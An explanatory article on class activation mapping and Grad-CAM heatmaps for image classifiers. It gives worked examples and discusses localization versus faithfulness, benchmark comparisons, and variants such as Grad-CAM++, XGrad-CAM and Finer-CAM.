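# Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM: making, checking and using heatmaps of image evidence

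## What a class activation heatmap is

A class activation heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image, meant to mark the regions that support one answer from an image classifier. For a harbour photograph and the class "boat", the overlay might be red over a hull and blue everywhere else. Software builds it from the classifier's intermediate results, so it needs no second model and no record of where the boat is. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique as class activation mapping (CAM). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extended it to a much wider range of networks, and dozens of variants have followed.

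### From image to class score

CAM was first developed for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), and its vocabulary comes from them. A CNN classifier starts with a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs and low elsewhere. This grid is called a feature map, or channel. For instance, one channel might respond to ropes and have high values wherever a boat's rigging appears. The last convolutional layer in one of Zhou and colleagues' networks has 1,024 channels, each a grid of 14 × 14 cells.

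The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can influence it. With 3 × 3 filters, a cell in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, and a cell in the second layer depends on a 5 × 5 patch. In deep layers the patch can cover much of the image, so a cell's position only roughly indicates where its evidence is.

Most networks apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU) between layers. This function replaces negative numbers with zero, so −1.3 becomes 0 and 2.5 stays 2.5.

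The head follows the convolutional layers and turns the feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit. In the simplest heads, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, and each class score is a weighted sum of those means. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For example, logits of 3 for boat, 1 for train and 0 for horse become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Heatmap methods usually use the logit, since the probability of "boat" can rise merely because the score for "train" has fallen.

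A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when some number inside the network changes slightly. If raising one cell of a feature map by 0.01 raises the boat logit by 0.02, the gradient at that cell is 2. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every cell of a layer, so getting them takes little compute.

### The shared formula

Most of the methods combine these ingredients in the same way. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 method papers published since 2016, give a common form that amounts to this:

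heatmap for a class = ReLU( sum over all channels of: channel weight × feature map )

The channel weight is a single number for the whole feature map that measures how much that channel matters to the class. Suppose a network has two channels of 2 × 2 cells. One responds to rigging and has a weight of 0.5 for "boat", and the other responds to foliage and has a weight of −1.

| Cell | Rigging map | Foliage map | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
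|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The heatmap is hottest at the top right, where the rigging is. The ReLU has removed the foliage, which counted against "boat". Zhou and colleagues' original formula has no ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues added it to keep only the evidence for the class. They found that maps without it sometimes spread beyond that class and localized objects less well.

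To make the picture, the software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and upsamples the grid to the size of the image by interpolation. It then assigns colours and overlays the result on the photograph. Rescaling makes the hottest cell equally red whether the evidence for the class was strong or faint, so colours are not comparable between images. When a 14 × 14 grid is laid over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and the smooth outlines in the finished picture come from the interpolation.

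The methods differ mainly in three choices:

- The channel weights. CAM reads them from the classifier's head, Grad-CAM averages gradients, and some later methods measure how the score responds to changes in the input or the network.
- The target layer, meaning the layer that supplies the feature maps. The usual choice is the last convolutional layer, which has the most class-specific information of any layer that still keeps a spatial grid.
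- The target score. It is usually the logit of one class, but Selvaraju and colleagues also used words in a caption and answers to questions about an image. Finer-CAM, a method for telling similar species or car models apart, uses the difference between two classes' logits.

Some methods in the family fit the formula only loosely. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies every cell by its own gradient and so has no single weight per channel.

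Each class has its own weights, so the same photograph yields a different map for each class. In Selvaraju and colleagues' example, a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Maps with this property are called class-discriminative. Several older techniques that trace gradients back to individual pixels produce sharper images but are not class-discriminative, and their results for the cat and the dog look nearly identical.

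### What people use the maps for

The first use of class activation maps was to locate objects without training on location labels. Training a network to locate objects normally requires people to draw boxes around them in a great many images. Giving each image a single label takes much less work. Zhou and colleagues trained only on such labels, then drew boxes around the hot regions of their maps. Their error rate was 37.1% on the 2014 ImageNet localization benchmark, which allows five guesses per image and accepts a guess only if its class is right and its box sufficiently overlaps the true one. AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, had an error rate of 34.2%, and a box-trained version of GoogLeNet, the architecture they had adapted, had 26.7%.

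Heatmaps have a separate use in explaining predictions. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The Grad-CAM maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team then added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The improvement is evidence, independent of the heatmaps, that the original network had been using gender.

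Researchers also offer the maps as a sign that a model can be trusted. After building a classifier, often a medical one, they print a few heatmaps in which the red patch lies where an expert would look. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, collected 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or close relatives to vision transformers, a newer type of network, and observe that researchers often use the method to support claims of trustworthiness, including in high-stakes fields.

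A heatmap has to meet a different standard for each of these uses. To locate an object, the map only has to land on it, whatever the classifier's reasons were. To explain a classification, the map has to match those reasons, even if they are bad. To reassure users, the map has to show correctly what the model used, and the model must have used the right thing. A red patch on a lesion doesn't by itself show that the model used the lesion.

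### Localization and faithfulness

Localization is agreement between a heatmap and a region that people have marked, such as a box around a boat or the outline of a tumour. Faithfulness is agreement between a heatmap and what the model relied on for its output, so measuring it, unlike measuring localization, requires the model. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as whether the regions that a map ranks as important affect the output under a specified intervention, such as blanking them out.

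A boat classifier shows how the two can part. Most photographs of boats contain water, so a network can score well by detecting water and ignoring the boat. Draelos and Carin point out that a correct explanation of such a network should highlight the water. A faithful map would then miss the boat, and its localization score would be poor because the explanation was right. There are four possible combinations:

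| The model relied on | The map highlights | Localization | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Boat | Good | Good |
| Water | Water | Poor | Good |
| Water | Boat | Good | Poor |
| Boat | Water | Poor | Poor |

The heatmaps in the first and third rows both show a red patch on a boat, so someone who sees only the heatmap cannot tell the two cases apart. In the third, however, the classifier will fail on an image of a boat in a dry dock.

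*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of everyday photographs. Sails that rose in front of the horizon counted against "boat" because they hid the water. In a picture of a shipwreck on land, the evidence counted strongly against "boat", and the classifier predicted "aeroplane". For a neural network tested on the same picture, the outline of the wreck counted towards "boat". Average precision for boats on the benchmark was 71% for the water-based classifier and 77% for the neural network, so the scores gave little warning of the problem. The water-based classifier was of an older type, a Fisher-vector classifier, and the researchers inspected it with a heatmap method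 from outside the CAM family. The case therefore shows that a classifier can rely on an object's surroundings, but not how CAM behaves when one does.

In *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) found that CAM's maps tended to include background that regularly accompanied an object, such as water with boats, tracks with trains and snow with snowmobiles. To fix this, they grouped the network's internal features for each class into a few clusters and had a person mark each cluster as object or distractor, which took under six hours for 1,000 classes. They then deleted the distractor regions from the maps. Localization accuracy rose from 42% to 80% for speedboats and from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles.

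They did not retrain the classifier, so it still relied on the same evidence. In CAM, each cell of the map is a share of the class score, as the next section derives, so the deleted regions had contributed to the score. The edited maps located speedboats better but were worse explanations of why the network had classified an image as "speedboat". Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, reports a similar trade-off, in which a new map improved accuracy under a strict overlap test but was the least faithful of the three compared.

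A map can also have one of these two properties without the other when the model has learned nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues' maps for "hen" and for "briard", a breed of dog, concentrate on the animal's head, which distinguishes it from other classes. A faithful map of this kind covers only a small part of a box drawn around the whole animal.

Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object should never be used to grade an explanation method. They argue that no person can draw the region a model used, since anyone who could would not need heatmaps. They do allow overlap to be used to judge the model when the explanation method is known to be faithful. Low overlap then suggests that the model uses the background, but it can also mean that the model uses a small part of the right object, such as the hen's head.

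Researchers disagree about how to establish that a method is faithful. Draelos and Carin accept only mathematical proof, and they provide one for HiResCAM on networks that end in a single fully connected layer (one weighted sum per class). Proof gives a firmer answer than experiments but covers only some networks. Most other researchers test faithfulness by experiment, hiding parts of the image and recording how the score changes. This works on any network, but Akter and colleagues note that the results depend on how the regions are hidden and what replaces them.

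### From CAM to foundation models

CAM appeared in December 2015 and was presented at a major computer vision conference in 2016. It worked only for networks in which global average pooling comes directly before the final weighted sum, so other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained first. Grad-CAM removed that restriction within a year by taking the channel weights from gradients. Grad-CAM++ (2018) changed how the gradients are combined to cover several objects of the same class. In 2020, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM dropped gradients and measured changes in the class score directly, which required many more runs of the network. Other researchers sought finer detail by drawing on earlier layers, as LayerCAM does. Others used the maps purely for localization, as a starting point for training segmentation models, which label every pixel.

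Vision transformers, which came later, cut an image into square patches, represent each patch by a vector called a patch token, and exchange information between patches at every layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) explains that the CAM formula carries over directly to transformers that simply average their patch tokens before classifying. Other designs have no single obvious counterpart to a feature map, and Wall and colleagues found that most of the papers in their audit did not fully specify how they had adapted Grad-CAM.

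The most recent methods in Eshghi and colleagues' review involve foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many uses. Some methods explain the foundation model itself. For example, a heatmap for CLIP, which matches images with text, depends on the wording of the text prompt. Other methods use a foundation model to improve the map of an ordinary classifier. They use the object outlines produced by SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, or the similarities between image regions in DINO, a network trained without labels. Eshghi and colleagues note that a map made with SAM's help partly reflects what SAM has learned about the shapes of objects. The map may therefore fit the boat more closely regardless of what the classifier relied on.

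## Computing a class activation map and drawing a box from it

The original CAM requires a network in which a single linear layer follows global average pooling. The class score in such a network is a sum of contributions from the cells of the last feature maps, so CAM only needs to place each contribution at its cell's position on the grid.

### Splitting the class score among the cells

Take one class. Let wₖ be its weight for channel k, let Aₖ(x) be the value of that channel's feature map at cell x, and let N be the number of cells. The head averages each feature map and then adds up the weighted averages:

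score = Σₖ wₖ × [ (1/N) Σₓ Aₖ(x) ]

Both steps use only addition and multiplication by constants, so they can swap places. Weighting the maps first and averaging afterwards gives the same number:

score = (1/N) Σₓ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(x) ]

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the class activation map's value at cell x. The class score is therefore the mean of the map, and each cell contributes its value divided by N. Zhou and colleagues pool by summing instead of averaging, so their score is the sum of the map, which is N times the mean. They also set the bias, a constant that a linear layer usually adds to each score, to zero. In a network with a bias, the score is the map's mean plus the bias.

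Suppose a network has two channels of 2 × 2 cells and two classes. The weights for "cat" are 2 and 1, and the weights for "dog" are −1 and 3.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Cat map | Dog map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The network computes its class scores from the channel means, which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 for "cat" and −1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 for "dog". These scores match the means of the two maps. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of about 88% and 12%.

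A ReLU leaves the cat map unchanged but replaces the −4 in the dog map with 0. The dog heatmap then shows a single hot cell at the bottom right, with no sign that the top left counted against "dog". The mean of the dog map also rises to 1.5, three times the actual score, so averaging the map no longer gives the network's output.

A negative value that the ReLU removes can become positive without changing the class probabilities. Oh and Noh (2025) point out in *Beyond Softmax* that softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding 2 to both classes' weights for channel 1 changes the cat weights to 4 and 1 and the dog weights to 1 and 3. The scores become 4.5 and 2.5, and the probabilities stay at 88% and 12%. But the top left of the dog map becomes +4, so the ReLU no longer removes it. Two networks that classify every image identically can therefore have different maps.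 The difference between the cat map and the dog map is the same in both networks, which is an argument for explaining one class relative to another.

As a remedy, Oh and Noh train a second head that gives each class its own yes-or-no output, and draw the map from that head. With CAM on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the share of correctly placed boxes rose by 0.03 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the network. With Grad-CAM, it rose by 10 points on one network and fell by 1 to 2 points on the other two. The ambiguity follows from the algebra, but its effect on box accuracy is usually small.

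### From map to box

Zhou and colleagues turn a map into a box in three steps:

1. Keep only the parts of the heatmap above 20% of its maximum.
2. If these form several separate regions, keep the largest connected one.
3. Draw the smallest upright rectangle that contains it.

The threshold strongly affects the box. For example, a dog might occupy the second, third and fourth cells of a strip with the values 1, 10, 4, 1.5 and 1. A threshold of 50% of the maximum keeps only the second cell, which contains the head. A 20% threshold adds the third cell but misses the hindquarters in the fourth. A 12% threshold keeps all three cells, so the box fits the dog exactly. The map alone doesn't show which threshold is right, so someone has to compare the boxes with the dog's true position.

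Zhou and colleagues' 2015 top-5 localization error of 37.1% on the ImageNet test set depended on how they selected boxes. With one box for each of the five most probable classes, the error was 42.9%. They reached 37.1% by using a tight and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes and one loose box for the third. This reduced CAM's gap to AlexNet, which was trained on boxes and had an error of 34.2%, from 8.7 points to 2.9. They chose this heuristic because it helped on the validation images, whose true boxes they could check against. Location labels therefore influenced the result, although the network never trained on them.

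Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the type of pooling matters. Global max pooling passes on only the highest value in each feature map. In the cat example, a second cell with the value 3 in channel 1 would add 1.5 to the cat score under average pooling and nothing under max pooling. Average pooling therefore rewards a network for responding to every useful part of an object, whereas under max pooling one part is enough. The team trained the same architecture both ways. Top-5 classification error was nearly equal, at 13.2% with average pooling and 13.9% with max pooling. Localization error on the validation images was 43.00% with average pooling and 45.26% with max pooling. This difference fits the explanation, but it is small, and maps from average-pooled networks still tend to miss much of the object.

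### Why the map covers only part of an object

Classification training rewards a network for telling classes apart. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, and legs and a tail are evidence for all of them, so they help much less than the head in distinguishing a briard from other breeds. Once the network can classify the image confidently and correctly from the head alone, the training loss is close to zero, and further training does little to make the network use the rest of the animal.

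Individual cells also have no labels of their own. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, describe CAM as a small classifier that scores every patch of the image but is trained only on the average of those scores. They prove that such a classifier can fail to locate an object even if it has learned perfectly how strongly each kind of patch predicts the label.

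Their example is a duck on a lake. Suppose that 60% of patches showing water come from duck photographs, but only 40% of patches showing webbed feet do, because geese and gulls have webbed feet too. A perfect patch classifier then gives water a higher score than feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the lake. A threshold can separate object from background only if every part of the object predicts the class at least as well as every part of the background.

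Choe and colleagues suggest changing the data. With enough photographs of empty lakes in the training set, the share of water patches that come from duck photographs might fall from 60% to 30%, below the figure for feet. Most researchers instead changed the training procedure, so that the network could not rely on the most distinctive part alone:

- Hide-and-Seek (2017) hides randomly chosen squares of each training image. When the head is hidden, the network has to recognise the dog from its body.
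- Adversarial complementary learning, or ACoL (2018), gives the network two heads. It erases the first head's hottest region from the feature maps, and the second head learns to classify from what is left.
- Self-produced guidance, or SPG (2018), treats the network's own most and least confident regions as provisional object and background masks, and trains on them.
- The attention-based dropout layer, or ADL (2019), erases hot regions inside the network during some training steps, without a second head.
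- CutMix (2019) pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion.

All five produce a classifier that differs from the original. If a network trained on partly hidden dogs has a map that covers the whole body, the map may accurately show what that network uses, but it does not show that the original classifier used the body.

### Comparing CAM with its successors on equal terms

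Published results suggested steady progress. The usual measure was top-1 localization, which counts an image as correct if the network's first guess at the class is right and its box has an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 50% with the true box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Between 2016 and 2019, the best reported score rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

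Choe and colleagues doubted that the maps had improved this much, partly because the box depends on the threshold as well as the map. Suppose a later method widens the map of the five-cell strip from 1, 10, 4, 1.5, 1 to 1.5, 10, 7, 5, 1.5. At a fixed threshold of 20%, only the new map gives a perfect box, but the old map gives the same box at 12%. In one of their real examples, a duck, Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread the heat from the face over the body, but the best box each map could give was about as good as CAM's.

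Papers also rescaled their maps differently, some dividing by the maximum and others first shifting the minimum to zero. In the dog map above, before any ReLU, shifting first moves the two empty cells from 0 to 40% of the maximum, which puts them over a 20% threshold.

The other reason was hidden supervision. Later methods had more settings to choose, such as how much of an image to hide, and some researchers had chosen them by looking at results on the test set, even though in principle these methods use no location labels.

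To remove both problems, Choe and colleagues split each dataset into a large training set with class labels only, a small validation set with location labels (about 5 to 10 images per class), and a test set. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for every method and used the location labels to pick the best. They compared CAM and the five later methods on three network architectures and three datasets (ImageNet, CUB and a subset of OpenImages). They scored each method on its map for the true class, so classification errors did not count. For ImageNet and CUB, they measured box accuracy at each method's best threshold. For OpenImages, which has object outlines, they measured average precision over pixels at all thresholds.

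CAM averaged 63.8%, and the best later method scored 0.2 points higher. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) extended the study in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They averaged box accuracy over loose, medium and strict overlap rules, and used object outlines for CUB. They also evaluated each network at the end of training instead of at its best moment, because the early peaks were largely noise. In this version, CAM averaged 64.5%, and every later method scored lower.

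| Method | Change from CAM, original study (points) | Change from CAM, extended study (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The averages hide some real differences. In the original study, for instance, ADL gained 2.0 points on CUB and lost 1.4 on ImageNet. But no method was reliably better across datasets and architectures, although the published figures had implied otherwise.

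A simple baseline that involves no learning places a blob of heat at the centre of every image. It averaged 52.3% in the original study, only 11.5 points below CAM, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. A second baseline, a network trained directly on the validation set's location labels, averaged 75.7%, well above every weakly supervised method. Much of that lead came from CUB, where the network scored 92.0%. Every CUB image contains a bird, so the few training examples all show the same shape. On ImageNet the lead over CAM was less than 3 points. Choe and colleagues concluded that anyone with a few location labels would probably do better to train on them than to use them for choosing settings.

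Localization is harder with no location labels at all than it is in this protocol. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) chose networks by classification accuracy and set thresholds automatically from each map, and localization accuracy fell considerably. In their CUB experiments, localization typically peaked early in training and then declined while classification was still improving, so the best classifier was a poor choice for drawing boxes. When they replaced human labels with approximate boxes generated by existing tools, they recovered accuracy comparable to selection with true boxes. Some of those tools had been trained on boxes from other datasets.

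### Localization with pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy has since risen well beyond CAM's, mostly because researchers now start from vision transformers pretrained on very large image collections without labels. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) leaves DINOv2, a successor to DINO trained on 142 million images, unchanged and adds a small head that divides the patches among three maps: foreground, background and ambiguous. Training requires the foreground patches to predict the image's label and the background patches not to.

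Given the true class, TriLite drew boxes that met the 50% overlap rule on 77.9% of ImageNet images. Sabaghi and Oramas list CAM at 59.0%, but that figure is for an older network. Choe and colleagues' best tuned CAM reached 65.3% under the same rule, so the gain over a strong CAM is closer to 13 points than to 19. Much of that gain comes from the pretrained network. With the same head, a transformer of similar size reached 71.7% when trained on ImageNet labels and 73.2% when trained on ImageNet by the original DINO method. Replacing the three maps and their special background loss with a plain division into foreground and background lowered the score by only 1.4 points.

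TriLite's map does not explain its classification. A separate branch predicts the class, so the map's values do not add up to the class score as CAM's do. The map is also the same whichever class is chosen, which Sabaghi and Oramas name as a limitation for images with several kinds of object. The duck-and-lake problem also remains, as the map covers large parts of the surroundings in some images of basketballs and skis.

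Larger or newer pretrained models do not necessarily localize objects better. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) measured the share of a transformer's attention that falls inside the true box, where attention is the weight the model's summary token gives to each patch. For DINOv3, a later model in the DINO series, the share on a set of bird photographs was 76.7% in a version with 21 million parameters and 57.7% in one with 6.7 billion. Small size was not enough, however, since a small transformer trained on ImageNet labels localized poorly, while one of the same design trained without labels did well.

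Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, studied the related task of finding an object by grouping patches with similar features, without further training. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did much worse at this than the original DINO. When Lin and colleagues gave the models images of pure noise, a few directions in the models' features still formed smooth patterns across the grid. In ordinary photographs these patterns dominated the comparison between patches, so the groups followed the patterns instead of the objects. Scaling those directions down raised one DINOv3 model's success rate on a standard benchmark from 42.5% to 68.1%.

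*DINOv3* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, had reported the opposite ranking, with the model's largest version ahead of both predecessors at 66.1% on the same benchmark. But that paper used the network's final outputs, while Lin and colleagues used the keys, an intermediate quantity in the last attention layer. The choice of features, like the choice of CAM's threshold, is made after training and can decide which model appears to localize better.

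People who only need to find objects can now do so more directly with a segmentation model. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every matching object in an image. On LVIS, a benchmark with a large vocabulary of objects, it scored 48.8 without training on that dataset, against a previous best of 38.5. It is not weakly supervised, since its high-quality training data include 52 million object masks. Its outlines also do not show why another classifier labelled an image "cat", because that classifier plays no part in producing them.

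Image-level labels are still useful alongside such models. *TAG* (2026) uses them to adapt SAM 3 to new collections of images without drawing new masks. In one variant, a vision-language model supplies even the labels by estimating which classes each image contains.

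## Weighting channels by gradients: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM

CAM needs a single weight linking each feature map to a class, and many networks don't have one. In VGG-16, a CNN used in many of the experiments below, two layers of neurons are between the last feature maps and the class scores, and each cell of a feature map has its own connections to them. Grad-CAM estimates a weight for each channel from gradients, so it works without changes to the network.

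### The Grad-CAM procedure

1. Choose a target score, such as the logit for "cat".
2. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the target layer.
3. Backpropagate from the target score to that layer, which gives a gradient for every cell of every channel.
4. Average the gradients within each channel. The average is the channel weight.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
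6. Apply a ReLU, then rescale and upsample the map.

If gₖ(x) is the gradient of the target score at cell x of channel k, and N is the number of cells, step 4 is:

Grad-CAM weight of channel k = (1/N) Σₓ gₖ(x)

Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM on a network where a single linear layer follows global average pooling. The linear layer multiplies each channel's mean over N cells by its CAM weight wₖ, so the gradient of the score is wₖ/N at every cell of channel k. The average gradient, which is the Grad-CAM weight, is therefore also wₖ/N, and rescaling the map removes the common factor of 1/N. In the earlier two-channel example, where N is 4, the cat weights of 2 and 1 become 0.5 and 0.25, so the map's values of 8 and 2 become 2 and 0.5.

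The proof applies only to the last feature maps of such a network. In VGG-16 the gradients differ from cell to cell, and Draelos and Carin show that averaging them can highlight places the network did not use.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on an ordinary VGG-16 with CAM on a version rebuilt around global average pooling. Top-1 localization error on ImageNet was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 57.2% for CAM. The rebuilt network also misclassified 3 percentage points more images, and each of those counts as a localization error, so Grad-CAM's small lead does not show that its maps were better. With five guesses per image, CAM had the lower error, 45.1% compared with 46.4% for Grad-CAM. Removing the ReLU in step 6 made a much larger difference, raising Grad-CAM's top-1 error from 59.7% to 75.0% in a simpler version of the test.

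### Choosing the target score

Grad-CAM can explain any number that the network computes by differentiable steps, and the map depends on which number is chosen. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering network for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" covered the lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

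For a classifier, the target is usually the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2022) report in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that some software instead uses the softmax probability, which is often easier to obtain from a model that someone else supplied.

The two targets can give different maps because a softmax probability depends on every class's logit. With two classes, the gradient of the "cat" probability is proportional to the gradient of the cat logit minus that of the dog logit. In the two-channel example, leaving out the common factor, the weights for that difference are 2 − (−1) = 3 and 1 − 3 = −2. The map for the cat's probability is then 12 at the top left and −4 at the bottom right, compared with 8 and 2 in the logit map. The bottom right appears only in the logit map because it counts slightly towards "cat" but more towards "dog".

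Using the probability also avoids the ambiguity that Oh and Noh describe, in which two networks with identical probabilities have different logit maps. But the map then shows what favours "cat" over the alternatives, which can differ from what raises the "cat" logit. Many medical classifiers instead use a sigmoid output to give each finding its own yes-or-no probability. That probability depends on only one logit, so the logit and the probability give the same Grad-CAM map after rescaling.

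A third option is to reverse the sign of the gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, because it marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. For "dog" in the two-channel example, the weights of −1 and 3 become 1 and −3, and the only hot cell is the top left, where the cat is. Emptying that cell would raise the dog score from 0.5 to 1.5. Before the ReLU, the counterfactual map is the ordinary map with its signs reversed, so it shows the evidence that the ordinary heatmap discards.

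### When maps differ between classes, and when they don't

A Grad-CAM map is class-discriminative only to the extent that the classes weight the channels differently. Negative weights help separate classes too. Suppose a fur channel has a weight of 1 for "dog" and an activation of 3 on both a cat and a dog. On its own, it would mark both animals in the dog map. If a whisker channel has a weight of −2 for "dog" and an activation of 3 on the cat and 0 on the dog, the map's value at the cat becomes 3 − 6 = −3, which the ReLU sets to zero, and the value at the dog stays at 3.

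A class's map can cover the right object even when the network gives that class almost no probability, so a well-placed map is not evidence that the network predicts the class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a cat and a dog, too slightly for a person to notice, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still covered the right animals, although each class now had a probability below one in a quadrillion. The team presents this as robustness to adversarial noise.

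Two classes get nearly identical maps when their weights are nearly identical. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two birds with blue bodies that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. A classifier can tell them apart, but the blue body raises both logits, so it dominates both maps.

Finer-CAM changes the target to the difference between the two logits. For a class c and a similar class d, each channel's weight becomes:

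weight for c − γ × weight for d

γ sets how much of the other class's weights to subtract. Suppose the body channel has a weight of 3 for both birds, and the wing channel has a weight of 1 for the grosbeak and 0 for the grandala. With γ at 0, the method is ordinary Grad-CAM, and the body counts three times as much as the wing. With γ at 1, only the wing is left. At the default of 0.6, the weights are 1.2 for the body and 1 for the wing, so both still show. The final map averages comparisons with the three most similar classes. It needs no pictures of those classes, because the classifier already contains their weights. Subtracting finished heatmaps gives a different result, because the ReLU has already removed their negative values.

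Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM by masking the hottest 5% of pixels and measuring how much more confidence the true class lost than its most similar rival. The difference was 0.192 for Finer-CAM and 0.174 for Grad-CAM on a set of 525 bird species, and 0.112 and 0.101 on CUB. Some of this gain is expected, because the test measures how well a heatmap separates a class from its most similar rival, which is what Finer-CAM is designed to do. The two methods were almost equal on a standard deletion test, which tracks only the true class as pixels are removed. Finer-CAM is therefore best understood as a tool for the narrower task of explaining why a model chose one class over a similar one, such as a grosbeak over a grandala, and not as a more accurate version of Grad-CAM.

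### Grad-CAM++ and images with several objects

Grad-CAM++ is designed to correct Grad-CAM's bias against small objects. Suppose a 4 × 4 grid contains a large boat that activates eight cells of one channel and a small boat that activates one cell of another. The activation and gradient are both 1 in every active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the large boat's channel a weight of 8/16 and the small boat's a weight of 1/16, so the small boat is one-eighth as bright in the heatmap.

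Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum over positive gradients:

Grad-CAM++ weight of channel k = Σₓ αₖ(x) × ReLU(gₖ(x))

The coefficient αₖ(x) is meant to measure the importance of each cell. Its formula contains higher-order derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes:

αₖ(x) = second derivative / (2 × second derivative + Sₖ × third derivative)

Here Sₖ is the sum of the channel's activations, and the derivatives are those of the target score at cell x. To avoid computing them, the method takes the exponential of the logit as its target. The logit of a ReLU network changes along straight-line segments, so the second and third derivatives of its exponential are just exp(logit) times the square and the cube of the logit's gradient. Most of the formula then cancels:

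αₖ(x) = 1 / (2 + Sₖ × gₖ(x))

Where the gradient is zero, software sets α to zero. From here on, gₖ(x) is the gradient of the logit. The exponential also multiplies every channel weight by exp(logit), but rescaling removes that factor. For the large boat, α is 1/(2 + 8) at each of eight cells, so the weight is 0.8. For the small boat, α is 1/(2 + 1) at a single cell, so the weight is 0.33 and the small boat is now only 2.4 times fainter than the large one.

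### XGrad-CAM and its two axioms

Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, start from what a weight ought to achieve. They propose XGrad-CAM, which comes as close as it can to satisfying two requirements, or axioms:

- Sensitivity: the total heat that a channel adds to the map equals the drop in the class score when that channel is set to zero.
- Conservation: the values of the whole map add up to the class score.

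In a ReLU network, the class score equals the sum of activation times gradient over all cells and channels, plus a term that comes from the biases. If that term is small, and if removing one channel hardly alters the gradients of the others, a channel's share of the score is the sum of its own products. Dividing this share by the channel's total activation gives the weight:

XGrad-CAM weight of channel k = Σₓ (Aₖ(x) / Sₖ) × gₖ(x)

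XGrad-CAM still averages the gradients in each channel, but weights each cell's gradient in proportion to its activation. When the last convolutional layer is followed only by global average pooling and one linear layer, all gradients in a channel of that layer are equal. The type of average then makes no difference, so XGrad-CAM also reduces to CAM.

Fu and colleagues measured how far each method departs from the axioms on VGG-16's last layer. For Grad-CAM, the error was 31% of the total score change under the sensitivity axiom and 30% of the class score under conservation. XGrad-CAM reduced these to 8.5% and 5.1%. For Grad-CAM++, both errors were far above 100%. These errors matter less for the heatmap than their size suggests, because multiplying a whole map by a constant breaks both axioms but leaves the rescaled heatmap unchanged.

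### One channel, three weights

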